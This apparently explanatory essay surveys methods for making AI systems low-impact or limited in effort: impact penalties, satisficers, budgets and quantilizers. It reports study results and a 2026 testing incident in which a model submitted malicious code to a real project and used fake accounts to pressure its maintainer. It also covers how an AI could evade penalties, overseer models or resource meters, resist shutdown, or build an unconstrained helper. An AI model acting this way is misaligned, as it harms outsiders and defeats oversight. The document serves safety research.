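The AI only needs to estimate the variables, so nobody has to measure them. The hope is that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them, and that even a superintelligence would find it too hard to keep billions of them undisturbed at once.

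However, this formula could miss a complete transformation. Suppose the world is equally likely to end up in any of a million conditions without the AI, and in any of a million different conditions with it. The probability of each condition changes by only one in a million, so R is one in a million, even though none of the conditions possible without the AI can happen now. Adding up all the differences would catch this, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of their measure could also work.

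They also consider defining low impact as being hard to detect. If no trace remains of someone who lived in London in the 19th century, that person probably had little impact. Similarly, we could ask how much data from 50 years in the future an ideal reasoner would need to work out whether the AI had ever been on. The less data the reasoner needs, the larger the AI's impact.

### Setting the size of the penalty

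Developers could start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first thing it does might be dangerous.

Suppose the AI can do nothing, follow a careful plan with u = 0.5 and R = 10, or follow a drastic plan with u = 1 and R = 15. The careful plan is better than doing nothing only if μ is below 0.05, and better than the drastic plan only if μ is above 0.1, so no value of μ makes the AI choose the careful plan. When developers lower μ below about 0.067, the AI switches from doing nothing to the drastic plan.

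Now suppose the careful plan has u = 0.9 and the drastic plan has R = 100. The AI chooses the careful plan for any μ between about 0.001 and 0.09, a range wide enough that developers could easily pick a value within it. This is a good reason to follow Armstrong and Levinstein's advice to choose a task on which a modest effort earns nearly the maximum score. But developers can't usually list an AI's plans in advance, so they won't know which of these situations they are in.

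### A robot, a vase and a box of sushi

Researchers who tested impact penalties in simple games needed baselines that were easier to compute than a world where the AI was never switched on. Each baseline they tried gives the AI different incentives.

Suppose a robot works in a room with a conveyor belt. A vase on the belt will fall off the end and break unless the robot removes it, and the robot earns 10 points for doing so. A worker in the room is about to eat a box of sushi. The robot loses 4 points if the vase ends up in a different condition from the baseline, and another 4 if the sushi does.

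If the baseline is the *starting state*, the robot is penalized unless the vase is intact and the sushi uneaten. The robot saves the vase, but it would lose 4 points if the worker ate the sushi, so it does better to take the sushi away. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) calls this *interference*, which means that the AI stops changes that have nothing to do with it.

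Suppose the baseline is the *inaction* state, which is how things would be if the robot had never done anything. In that state, the vase is broken and the sushi is eaten, so the robot now has no reason to touch the sushi. But it loses 4 points if it leaves the vase intact, so it does best to save the vase, collect the 10 points, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*. For the same reason, an AI that cured a disease might want the patients to die afterward, as they would have done without it.

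*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot loses 4 points once for saving the vase. It loses another 4 if it puts the vase back, because by then the vase would stay intact if the robot did nothing.

| Plan | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
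| Do nothing | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Save the vase and leave the sushi | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Save the vase and take the sushi | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Save the vase, then put it back | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Only the stepwise baseline makes the sensible plan the best one, but the penalty has to look ahead to catch delayed effects. When the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. The penalty therefore has to compare two simulated futures, one in which the robot acts and then stops, and one in which it stops immediately.

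Doing nothing may be dangerous. An AI driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing for a moment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the penalty compares outcomes with doing nothing, the AI would face no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that the AI might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action.

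The stepwise baseline also discourages some tidying up that we would want. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot gets the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty. One fix is to return to the inaction baseline, which encourages tidying up, and to reward the robot for as long as its task stays done, so that it won't undo its work. But a robot that earns rewards for as long as it stays on has a reason to resist shutdown.

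### Measuring change without a list of objects

The example counted two objects because we already knew which ones mattered. A general measure has to work without such a list. One idea is to check whether the AI could still return to the baseline, but this treats all irreversible changes alike. An AI that has broken one vase has received the maximum penalty and gets no further penalty for breaking another 99.

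Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which asks how many possible states of the world the AI has put out of reach. If s is the current state and b is the baseline, the penalty is

average over all states x of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

where reach(s, x) is 1 if the AI is already in x, shrinks with the number of steps it needs to get there, and is 0 if it can't get there at all. In the simplest version, distance doesn't matter and reach is 1 for any state the AI can get to.

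Suppose a room has three vases, each intact or broken, which makes eight possible states. With every vase intact, the AI can reach all eight. Breaking one vase leaves four, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three leaves one, for a penalty of 0.875. Each further broken vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. With a hundred vases, the first would add 0.5, and the other 99 together would add slightly less than that. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could correct this, but someone would have to supply the weights.

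Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli generalized the idea as *attainable utility preservation*, which asks how well the AI could pursue various other goals. The designer picks a set of extra goals, often at random. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most that the AI could earn on goal i after taking action a. The AI's reward for the action is

task reward − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(nothing)]

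Suppose there are two extra goals, on which the AI could earn 10 and 20 if it did nothing now. An action that changes these to 8 and 26 shifts them by 2 and 6, so the penalty is λ × (2 + 6)/(10 + 20), or λ × 8/30. The extra goals don't need to include what people really want. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves vases harder to achieve, so an AI that protects its ability to pursue many random goals will probably also protect its ability to pursue the one people want.

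The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so in the example the AI gets a penalty of 6 for becoming *better* at the second goal. This matters for takeover because Turner's later theorems define power in a similar way, roughly as the most an agent could earn, averaged over many goals. An AI with this penalty therefore has a reason not to gather power, whereas one penalized only for lost options doesn't.

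### What happened in small games

Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of three baselines and three measures in gridworlds, which are games played on a few squares. They trained each program for 10,000 rounds and averaged the scores over 20 runs, with 1 for the desired behavior and 0 for the undesired one. In the sushi game, a program with no penalty scored 0.8. Programs penalized using the starting state as the baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility as the measure scored 0, because they took the dish off the belt. In the vase game, a program with no penalty scored 0.98, and programs with most of the penalties that used the inaction baseline scored 0.

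In both games, a badly designed penalty caused harm that an ordinary program mostly avoided. The penalties helped in a third game, where the shortest path to the goal permanently pushed a box into a corner. The program with no penalty scored 0 there, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1. With the stepwise baseline, those two penalties did well in all three games. However, the researchers set each penalty to the size that gave the best hidden safety score, which developers of a real system would not have.

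Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested their method in five gridworlds, including one in which the program could disable its own off switch. The full method behaved as intended in all five, compared with three for an earlier version of relative reachability and two for a program with no penalty. It needed as few as five random extra goals to work. The researchers credit the improvement mostly to the stepwise baseline and to counting gains as well as losses, and they expect relative reachability to do equally well with the same changes.

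The off-switch game also exposed a flaw that made the simplest version of the method fail. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay on, worth one point per step, and that each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points in all. Doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1 point, even though the program would be shut off for good if it kept doing nothing. The version that passed looked ahead several steps and assumed that the program would stay passive throughout.

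### SafeLife: the same mistake on a larger scale

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test side effects in a more complicated world. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. Small disturbances can therefore spread far. A program earns points for building or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for green patterns, and the researchers measure its side effects by how badly it damages them.

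One simple penalty subtracted λ points for every cell that differed from the starting state. On static levels, it reduced damage, but the agent also completed less of its task. With λ = 1 on the building task, damage to green patterns fell from 0.35 to 0.21 of the possible maximum, and the share of the task completed fell from 0.48 to 0.42.

Other levels contain devices that keep producing yellow cells at random. In the removal task on these levels, a penalty of λ = 0.5 reduced damage to green patterns slightly, from 0.28 to 0.23. But it raised disruption of yellow patterns from 0.09, about what chance would produce, to 0.91. The programs were destroying new cells to keep the board as it was at the start, like the robot taking away the sushi. In a separate test where programs only had to find an exit, even a penalty of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64 percent to 6.7 percent without reducing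 damage. The researchers had expected this penalty to do badly on changing levels, and chose it partly because it was easy to calculate.

Attainable utility preservation did better. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single extra goal, produced by a small neural network that compressed what the program saw into one number. On building levels with random yellow cells, the program earned 111 percent of an ordinary program's reward and caused 39 percent of the side effects. On one of the removal tasks, it prevented only about a quarter of the side effects, and the simple penalty did much better. Turner and colleagues also found that the program stopped moving when λ was too large.

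These results show that a penalty can reduce damage that nobody described in advance, even in a complicated environment. But they fall far short of the standard a superintelligence would require. Turner and colleagues mostly tested the programs on the same small sets of levels they had trained on, and even with the penalty, a program could still cause 39 percent of the usual damage.

### Adjusting the penalty as the AI works

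*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea for AI agents based on language models and gives a way to set λ without guessing. The main AI proposes several actions and gives each a utility. One option is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Weaker AI models act as overseers and score each action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the default, and the system takes the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty.

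After each action, the system finds out how much harm it did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adjusts λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the developers will accept, and η sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one fully harmful action, so λ stays level when one action in 20 is harmful.

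Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm over n actions is at most

α + [(λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1]/n

where λ_safe is a value of λ high enough to make the system always choose the default. If λ starts at 0, η is 0.3 and λ_safe is 3, the second part is 11/n. The guarantee for a 5 percent target is then 8.7 percent after 300 actions and about 5.4 percent after 3,000. It holds even if an adversary picks the situations. But it requires that the default does no harm, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, and that someone discovers the harm afterward.

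The main experiment used 300 real software problems from a test called SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each problem, with different amounts of effort. About half the time, it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough fix. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix in ten separate calls after seeing it alongside four random files from the project.

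| | Sabotaged fixes chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but this is little evidence of how well the overseers recognized sabotage. Suppose a system ignored the overseers, used the thorough fix on a random 9 percent of the problems, and used the minimal fix on the rest. It would also choose sabotaged fixes about 5 percent of the time, and would solve about 13.5 percent of the problems. The overseers improved on that by about two problems out of 300. Most of the safety came from using the minimal fix more often.

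The method did better in a text adventure game that records unethical acts. With a 15 percent target, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent, and the average reward was 55.5, compared with 54.0 for an AI with no penalty. Randomly mixing the most cautious strategy with the unrestricted one would have given a reward of about 46 at the same violation rate. However, the system had much better information about harm in the game, because a capable model had already counted the likely violations for each action in order to pick the default.

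Overman and Bayati say that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Developers might accept sabotage in 1 percent of software fixes, since they can find and repair it, but they could not learn the right λ from a successful takeover. The method also filters an AI's proposals but doesn't change its goals. An AI pursuing a harmful plan has a reason to make the plan look like the default. If it succeeds, the penalty is close to zero, and the λ needed to stop the plan would also block most useful work.

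### Telling good changes from bad ones

Lindner and colleagues argue that an impact penalty can't entirely avoid the need to tell an AI what people value, although it is attractive because it seems to. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and gets a penalty for each kilogram of waste. Suppose one process releases 100 kilograms of oxygen and another, equally productive, releases 10 kilograms of poison. The AI will choose the poison because it produces less waste. Raising the penalty won't change that choice until the penalty is so high that the AI shuts the plant down. An AI that discovered a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air would likewise have a reason not to use it.

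*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives a more extreme case, in which an AI calculates that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by how much mass is out of place, killing everyone on Earth would count as trivial compared with that shift.

Both examples use crude measures, and a better one would account for what matters to people. Naiff and Goel argue that developers could teach an AI such a measure more easily than a full set of human values. People who strongly disagree about whether an invasion is good still agree that it is a large change. When people disagree about the size of a change, the AI could use the largest estimate. It could also rely on rough signs of a large impact, since anything that made the Moon disappear would almost certainly affect things we care about. These are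 good reasons to think an AI needs to know less about our values to avoid catastrophe than to do what is best, though nobody has measured how much less.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) keeps the baseline but measures value instead of change. An AI does harm if people end up worse off, by their own preferences, than if nobody had deployed it. A robot that breaks a vase does harm but doesn't cause a catastrophe. The paper measures how bad the harm is on a scale from the value of the world without the AI down to the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. If the first is worth 100 and the second 0, an AI that leaves people with 20 has destroyed 80 percent of the value. This solves the problem of the chemical plant, because harmless waste no longer counts. But the measure is a tool for analyzing risk, and an AI could use it as a penalty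 only if it already knew what people preferred.

### Helpers, persuasion and large numbers of AIs

Attainable utility preservation gives an AI a reason not to gain power, but it measures only what the AI itself could do. Naiff and Goel report an argument by Armstrong that an AI could avoid most of the penalty by building a powerful machine that pursues the AI's goal but acts outside the AI's control. The machine's abilities wouldn't count as the AI's own, and the AI would remain as weak as before. Persuading a person to pursue the goal might work equally well.

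A measure that counts only losses, such as relative reachability, doesn't have this weakness, but only because the agent can gather power directly without any penalty. A powerful enough agent could keep its own options open while making enormous changes that might eliminate ours. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism and instead proposes limiting harm to others first, then using the objective to choose among the remaining actions. The billions of variables that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed also avoid the problem of helpers, because they describe the world regardless of who changed it.

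Even if every AI obeys its limit, their effects may add up. If each of 1,000 AIs is allowed to raise the price of grain by up to 0.1 percent, together they could multiply it by 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and many people would go hungry. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call this a patch for one problem. They add that people can run out of ideas for what might go wrong long before a design is safe. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), which is so far a research plan, proposes protecting a supervisor's ability to intervene in a whole group of agents, instead of protecting one agent's options. It notes that shutting everything down would satisfy any limit on risk but provide no useful service.

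### Can a low-impact AI do anything important?

People want advanced AI to cure diseases and make scientific discoveries, which are large changes that an impact penalty would discourage. The penalty may also discourage modest successes. If an AI visibly does something useful, people will report it, discuss it and perhaps change economic policy because of it, and a good enough AI can predict some of these effects. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suspect that for some tasks no penalty weight μ is safe, and the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

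They propose exempting the effects that people want from the penalty. For example, an AI might recommend one of 1,000 stocks, and its owners might later announce that the stock beat all the others. The AI compares the world in which it gave the advice and the announcement came with a world in which a random choice happened to be right. A random choice would be right one time in 1,000, so that world isn't strange, and the AI has to keep the world with its advice similar to it. The AI can make its owners rich, but the penalty still covers its other effects.

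For a larger task, they imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. One AI supplies the laser's horizontal coordinate and another supplies the vertical one. Each AI's objective counts only the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser will miss whatever coordinate the AI gives, so giving the correct one has almost no impact. In fact both AIs are on and both give the correct coordinate, so the laser hits the asteroid.

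The trick is clever, but it fails if the AIs can observe each other, because each would then have to act on an assumption it could see was false. People also need to know beforehand exactly which result they want and how to divide up the work. That is possible for aiming a laser, but much harder for open-ended research, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

Greater intelligence can make the problem worse. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI with an excellent model of physics could foresee how nearly all of its actions would change the weather. A penalty that counts such changes would stop it from doing anything, and a smaller penalty might fail to prevent real harm. Like Armstrong and Levinstein before them, they recommend comparing probabilities instead of single predicted futures, but in 2021 they knew of no working method that did so.

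### Who calculates the penalty?

The AI usually has to estimate its own impact, because predicting what would have happened otherwise requires a detailed model of the world. Naiff and Goel warn that this gives it a reason to tamper with the model. If it came to believe that its plans had little effect, it could carry them out without a penalty. Its idea of impact might also change as it learned more, much as someone who loses their religion stops thinking private blasphemy is serious. Naiff and Goel found little research on either problem in 2023. Armstrong and Levinstein were unsure whether an AI that could rewrite itself would keep the penalty.

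Turner noted that reward functions are not goals, so a penalty used in training may not become part of what the AI wants. For example, an AI could learn to avoid breaking vases in every situation it trained on without learning to avoid large changes in general.

For these reasons, some of the most practical repairs leave the judgment of impact to something outside the AI. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask a person before acting. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate model on human ratings of impact, though they note that the AI may learn to manipulate it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions POLAR, a 2026 guard for today's AI agents that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A guard like this can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it would be much less useful against a plan in which every step looked harmless.

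### Penalizing impact and penalizing resource use

Developers could instead subtract points for the electricity, hardware or materials that an AI uses. Such a penalty limits the AI's footprint, but it can favor plans that a penalty on impact would discourage. Suppose an AI needs information about a new drug. It could use 2,000 kilowatt-hours to simulate the drug in a sealed data center, or 1 kilowatt-hour to trick a hospital into testing the drug on patients. A penalty on electricity favors tricking the hospital, even though the simulation would have less impact.

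Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately leave the AI's own electricity use out of their list of variables, because an AI that is on always uses more power than one that is off, and counting that power would penalize it merely for running. They would allow the whole county's consumption on the list if the AI's share is too small to notice in the total. An AI that seized the county's power station would face a penalty, because the seizure would affect many other variables. An impact penalty can therefore deter expansion that people would notice and still let an AI use a lot of power, provided nobody else would miss it.

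A penalty on resources is far easier to apply than a penalty on impact, since a meter can measure electricity without anyone estimating what would have happened otherwise. But a meter on one data center doesn't record what the AI does with other people's computers. The AI could lower its reading by moving its work to machines it had broken into, even while its total use of resources grew.

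## Can an AI be built to do enough and then stop?

Developers can also try to limit how hard an AI works, without measuring its effect on the world. They could have it accept any plan that is good enough, give it a fixed budget, or restrict it to plans a person might plausibly try.

### Good enough

The social scientist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for behavior that aims for a certain level of result, called the aspiration level, instead of the best possible one. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes the standard version, in which an agent picks options at random until it finds one that exceeds the aspiration level, then stops searching and sticks with it.

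Suppose an AI has to deliver a cup of coffee. Walking to the café has a 97 percent chance of success, buying the café first has a 99 percent chance, and seizing control of the whole city has a 99.9 percent chance. A maximizer seizes the city. A satisficer that accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95 percent chance walks to the café if it considers the plans in this order, but seizes the city if it considers that plan first. Its safety depends on its search order as much as on the threshold.

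One improvement is to aim for a range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that find plans whose expected result falls inside a target range, then use safety criteria to choose among them. Designers can set ranges for several quantities at once, such as 9 to 11 cups of coffee for $20 to $40, without combining them into a single score. The upper limit rules out plans that average more than 11 cups. But because the range applies to the average, a coin flip between no cups and 20 cups also qualifies. So does a plan to seize the city and then deliver exactly ten cups. Designers have to write safety criteria that exclude such plans.

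A satisficer can also become reckless when it falls short. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) cites studies of foraging animals, which tend to prefer unreliable food sources when they expect to get less than they need and reliable ones when they expect more. Similarly, an AI that has to earn $1,000 by Friday, and counts any smaller sum as failure, should turn down a certain $900 for a 5 percent chance of $1,000. An AI that maximized its expected earnings would take the $900. The same paper finds that a satisficer never settles down if its aspiration level is too high, so an AI with an impossible task has no point at which to stop.

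### Fixed budgets

A budget handles impossible tasks better, because the AI has to stop after an hour, $100 or a fixed amount of computing, whether or not it has succeeded. Developers can also enforce a budget from outside, for example with a timer that cuts the power. The timer works regardless of the AI's goals, as long as the AI can't tamper with it or move to another computer.

Like a penalty on resource use, a budget limits an AI's footprint much more than its impact, and the AI could get around it by borrowing money or breaking into other people's machines. A time budget can also discourage caution. If asking a person for permission takes 40 minutes of an AI's one-hour limit, the AI has a reason not to ask. Stopping the clock while it waits for an answer would fix that.

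A fixed computing budget also limits an AI less over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to a sixth each year, a budget set today will allow as much in three years as one 216 times larger allows now. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page of the online supplement to their book, that a smarter agent with more resources can get far more done with the same effort. Developers would have to keep shrinking the budget while customers were discovering how much more the AI could do with it.

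### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a more mathematical design, the *quantilizer*, by its researcher Jessica Taylor. The announcement gives the example of an AI that maximizes its stock market winnings even if that causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a list of ordinary plans and the probability that a person would try each one. It ranks the plans by how well it expects them to do, keeps only the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, favoring plans that a person would be more likely to try.

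If a person would try plan a with probability p(a), the quantilizer tries it with probability at most p(a)/q. Plans outside the best fraction have no chance at all. Suppose plan a does harm h(a), which is zero or more. Then

expected harm ≤ sum over all plans of [p(a)/q] × h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behavior

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer chooses from the best 1 percent of plans, and its expected harm is at most 100 times that of ordinary behavior. If one ordinary trading plan in a billion would crash the market, the quantilizer would choose such a plan at most once in 10 million tries. It would reach that rate only if every plan that causes a crash ranked in the top 1 percent. If harmful plans were spread evenly through the ranking, the quantilizer would do no more harm than a person.

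Choosing a plan at random is attractive mainly because nobody has to know which plans are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one. A maximizer lacks this protection because it always takes the highest-ranked plan, however unusual it is.

A smaller q gives better results but weaker protection. The figures below assume that the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve.

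| Fraction q | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan | Largest possible increase in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 times |

Going from the best 1 percent to the best millionth less than doubles the gain in score, but it multiplies the limit on harm by 10,000, so there is rarely a good reason to make q tiny. *Embedded Agency* asks how anyone would estimate the expected harm of ordinary behavior, or decide how much risk to accept. Without an estimate of that harm, knowing that the AI's expected harm is at most 100 times as large doesn't tell us whether the AI is safe.

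The same arithmetic limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If one ordinary research plan in a billion would lead to a cure for cancer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10 million chance of choosing such a plan. The design suits tasks that people sometimes do very well, such as writing a good contract, but is of little use for tasks that people almost never manage, which are a large part of why people want a superintelligence.

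The protection weakens as the AI performs more tasks. Suppose ordinary behavior carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster per task, so that the quantilizer's risk is at most 100 times that, or one in 10,000. Over 10,000 tasks, a person would have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the quantilizer could have a 63 percent chance. The AI also has to apply the rule to whole plans. If it applied the rule to each step separately, a harmful plan that needed five unusual steps could become 100⁵, or 10 billion, times as likely.

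A quantilizer's safety depends on starting from ordinary human behavior, because most human plans don't involve taking over anything. Choosing at random isn't enough to make it safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the counting arguments about power from maximizers to quantilizers that initially treat all options as equally likely. Suppose 99 of 100 possible plans start with gaining power, and we know nothing about the AI's goal. Such a quantilizer will start by gaining power 99 percent of the time, whatever q is.

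Nobody has built a quantilizer for a powerful AI. When a reader of Forethought's newsletter brought up the idea, the reply was that it was "cool" but that how to train one is an open problem. A rough substitute is to generate 100 answers with a model that imitates people and use the best one. The chosen answer can't do more harm than all 100 combined, so its expected harm is at most 100 times that of a single answer. But this needs a model that behaves like an ordinary person, and the most capable models have had a lot of training meant to make them better than that.

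### The lazy AI and its hard-working helper

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a limit on an AI's effort would not last even if developers got it right at first. They give the example of a very lazy person who could create a servant to do all their work forever. The person's laziness would be a reason to create the servant. Yudkowsky gives a technical version of this argument in his essay for MIRI about the Earth's sunlight. An AI that accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success should accept a plan to build a maximizer, an AI that tries as hard as possible, if that plan has a 96 percent chance.

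The first step is valid, but it shows only that a satisficer would accept the plan, just as it would accept walking to the café. To predict whether it would build a maximizer, we need to know how often it would come across such a plan and choose it. Suppose one in every 1,000 acceptable plans involves building a maximizer, and the AI picks at random. It then has a 0.1 percent chance of building one on any given task, but a 63 percent chance of having built one after 1,000 tasks. A maximizer would have no reason to turn itself back into a satisficer, so the change could be permanent. This is a good reading of the statement in *Can we just make it lazy?* that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium". But if the AI considers simple plans first and stops at the first good one, the chance per task could be so low that it would never build a maximizer.

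Unlike a satisficer, a lazy AI wants to save effort, which gives it a reason to build a helper. Suppose each task takes it 10 hours, building a helper takes 1,000 hours, and handing over a task takes one hour. The helper saves 9 hours a task, so building it saves effort overall if there are at least 112 tasks. An AI that cares only about today's task should do the work itself, but one that wants to save effort over its whole existence should build the helper. So developers who want a lazy AI also need to give it a short time horizon.

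The lazy AI would also face its own version of the alignment problem. A helper with slightly different goals might do the wrong work, or take the server the lazy AI runs on. Checking the helper takes effort, which the lazy AI wants to avoid. This is a deterrent for an AI of roughly human ability, but a superintelligence might know how to build reliable helpers. It might also find it easier to remove its own laziness. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a lazy AI wouldn't mind "curing" itself if that took little effort, and an AI that edited only its laziness could keep its other goals.

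Developers could penalize the creation of helpers, for example by counting everything an AI's helpers do toward the AI's own work limit, whether or not it controls them. If a helper works for a million hours, all of those hours count toward the limit. But the AI would have to predict what its helpers will do. It would also be hard to define a helper, since most useful work leaves something behind that goes on working. A spreadsheet formula or a person who follows the AI's advice could count as a helper.

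It may be more practical to deny the AI the means to build a maximizer. If it can't change its own network, train new models or rent computers, it can't build one, at least while people control access to those things. A quantilizer already has some protection, because building a maximizer is just one of the plans it chooses among. With q = 0.01, it is at most 100 times as likely to choose that plan as the people it imitates. This limit is much more reassuring if it imitates accountants than if it imitates engineers at an AI company, who are more likely to build a maximizer.

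Yudkowsky has a deeper reason for pessimism, which he illustrates with the chess program Stockfish. It fights for every pawn because it searches for moves that lead to a win, not because it has any passion for pawns. A version that eased off once it was sure to win would not be simpler to build. He and Soares think that "push on reality in this direction" is also a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They expect training on hard problems to produce the simpler structure.

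The chess example supports only part of this. A stopping rule can be a single line of code, and people can turn down Stockfish's skill level. As Yudkowsky would expect, that restraint is added to a program that otherwise plays to win. But it stays in place because Stockfish can't rewrite itself. His argument is much stronger for a system that can rewrite itself and that developers have trained to remove whatever limits its performance.

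### Would a company sell an AI that stops?

Even if developers could make an easygoing AI, they might not want to. Yudkowsky expects OpenAI would replace an AI that did little, and he argues that if OpenAI settled for one, Meta or a dozen startups would keep going. AI companies advertise that their systems will cure cancer and aging, and he doubts an AI could do this without being tenacious.

The way companies train AI gives him some support. Scale AI supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple. It said in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning. The share had probably been less than a quarter six months earlier. In this kind of training, a model gets a goal and has to work out how to achieve it, for example by finding its way around a banking website.

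But customers pay for finished tasks rather than unlimited effort. Someone who asks an AI to fix one line of a program doesn't want a bill for rewriting all of it. An AI that stops when the job is done also leaves its owner with more computing power to sell. Commercial pressure may therefore favor AIs that stop after they succeed. Companies have much less commercial reason to want an AI that gives up when it is stuck, because customers can easily see that a job is unfinished but may never notice the shortcuts a more persistent AI took to finish it.

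### What happened when an agent got stuck

A test of hacking skill has a natural end, because the model has nothing more to gain once it retrieves a hidden piece of data called the "flag". In one such test in 2024, described in an earlier section, the o1 model restarted a broken program. That was a mild case of persistence, and more serious cases followed in 2026.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave this kind of task to Claude Mythos 5, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the target was a simulated network, but AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted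 malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

A single flag would have fully met the model's goal, and the model went too far because it hadn't captured one. When a goal is either met or not, a satisficer and a maximizer behave in much the same way until they meet it. The model also sought things only because they might help it capture the flag, such as false identities and influence over a stranger. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, in a system whose task could be fully completed.

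To find out why it happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to say, in various ways, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits on average, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task instead of being asked, it attacked in every run, even after 16 edits.

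The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is alarming but far below the rate without the prohibition. The direct order restrained this model much better than evidence that its actions would hurt someone.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on them. Each scenario began after several failed attempts at the assigned target. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main kind of reason in its reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack.

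| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
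| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might well attack. The rate rose with ability from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

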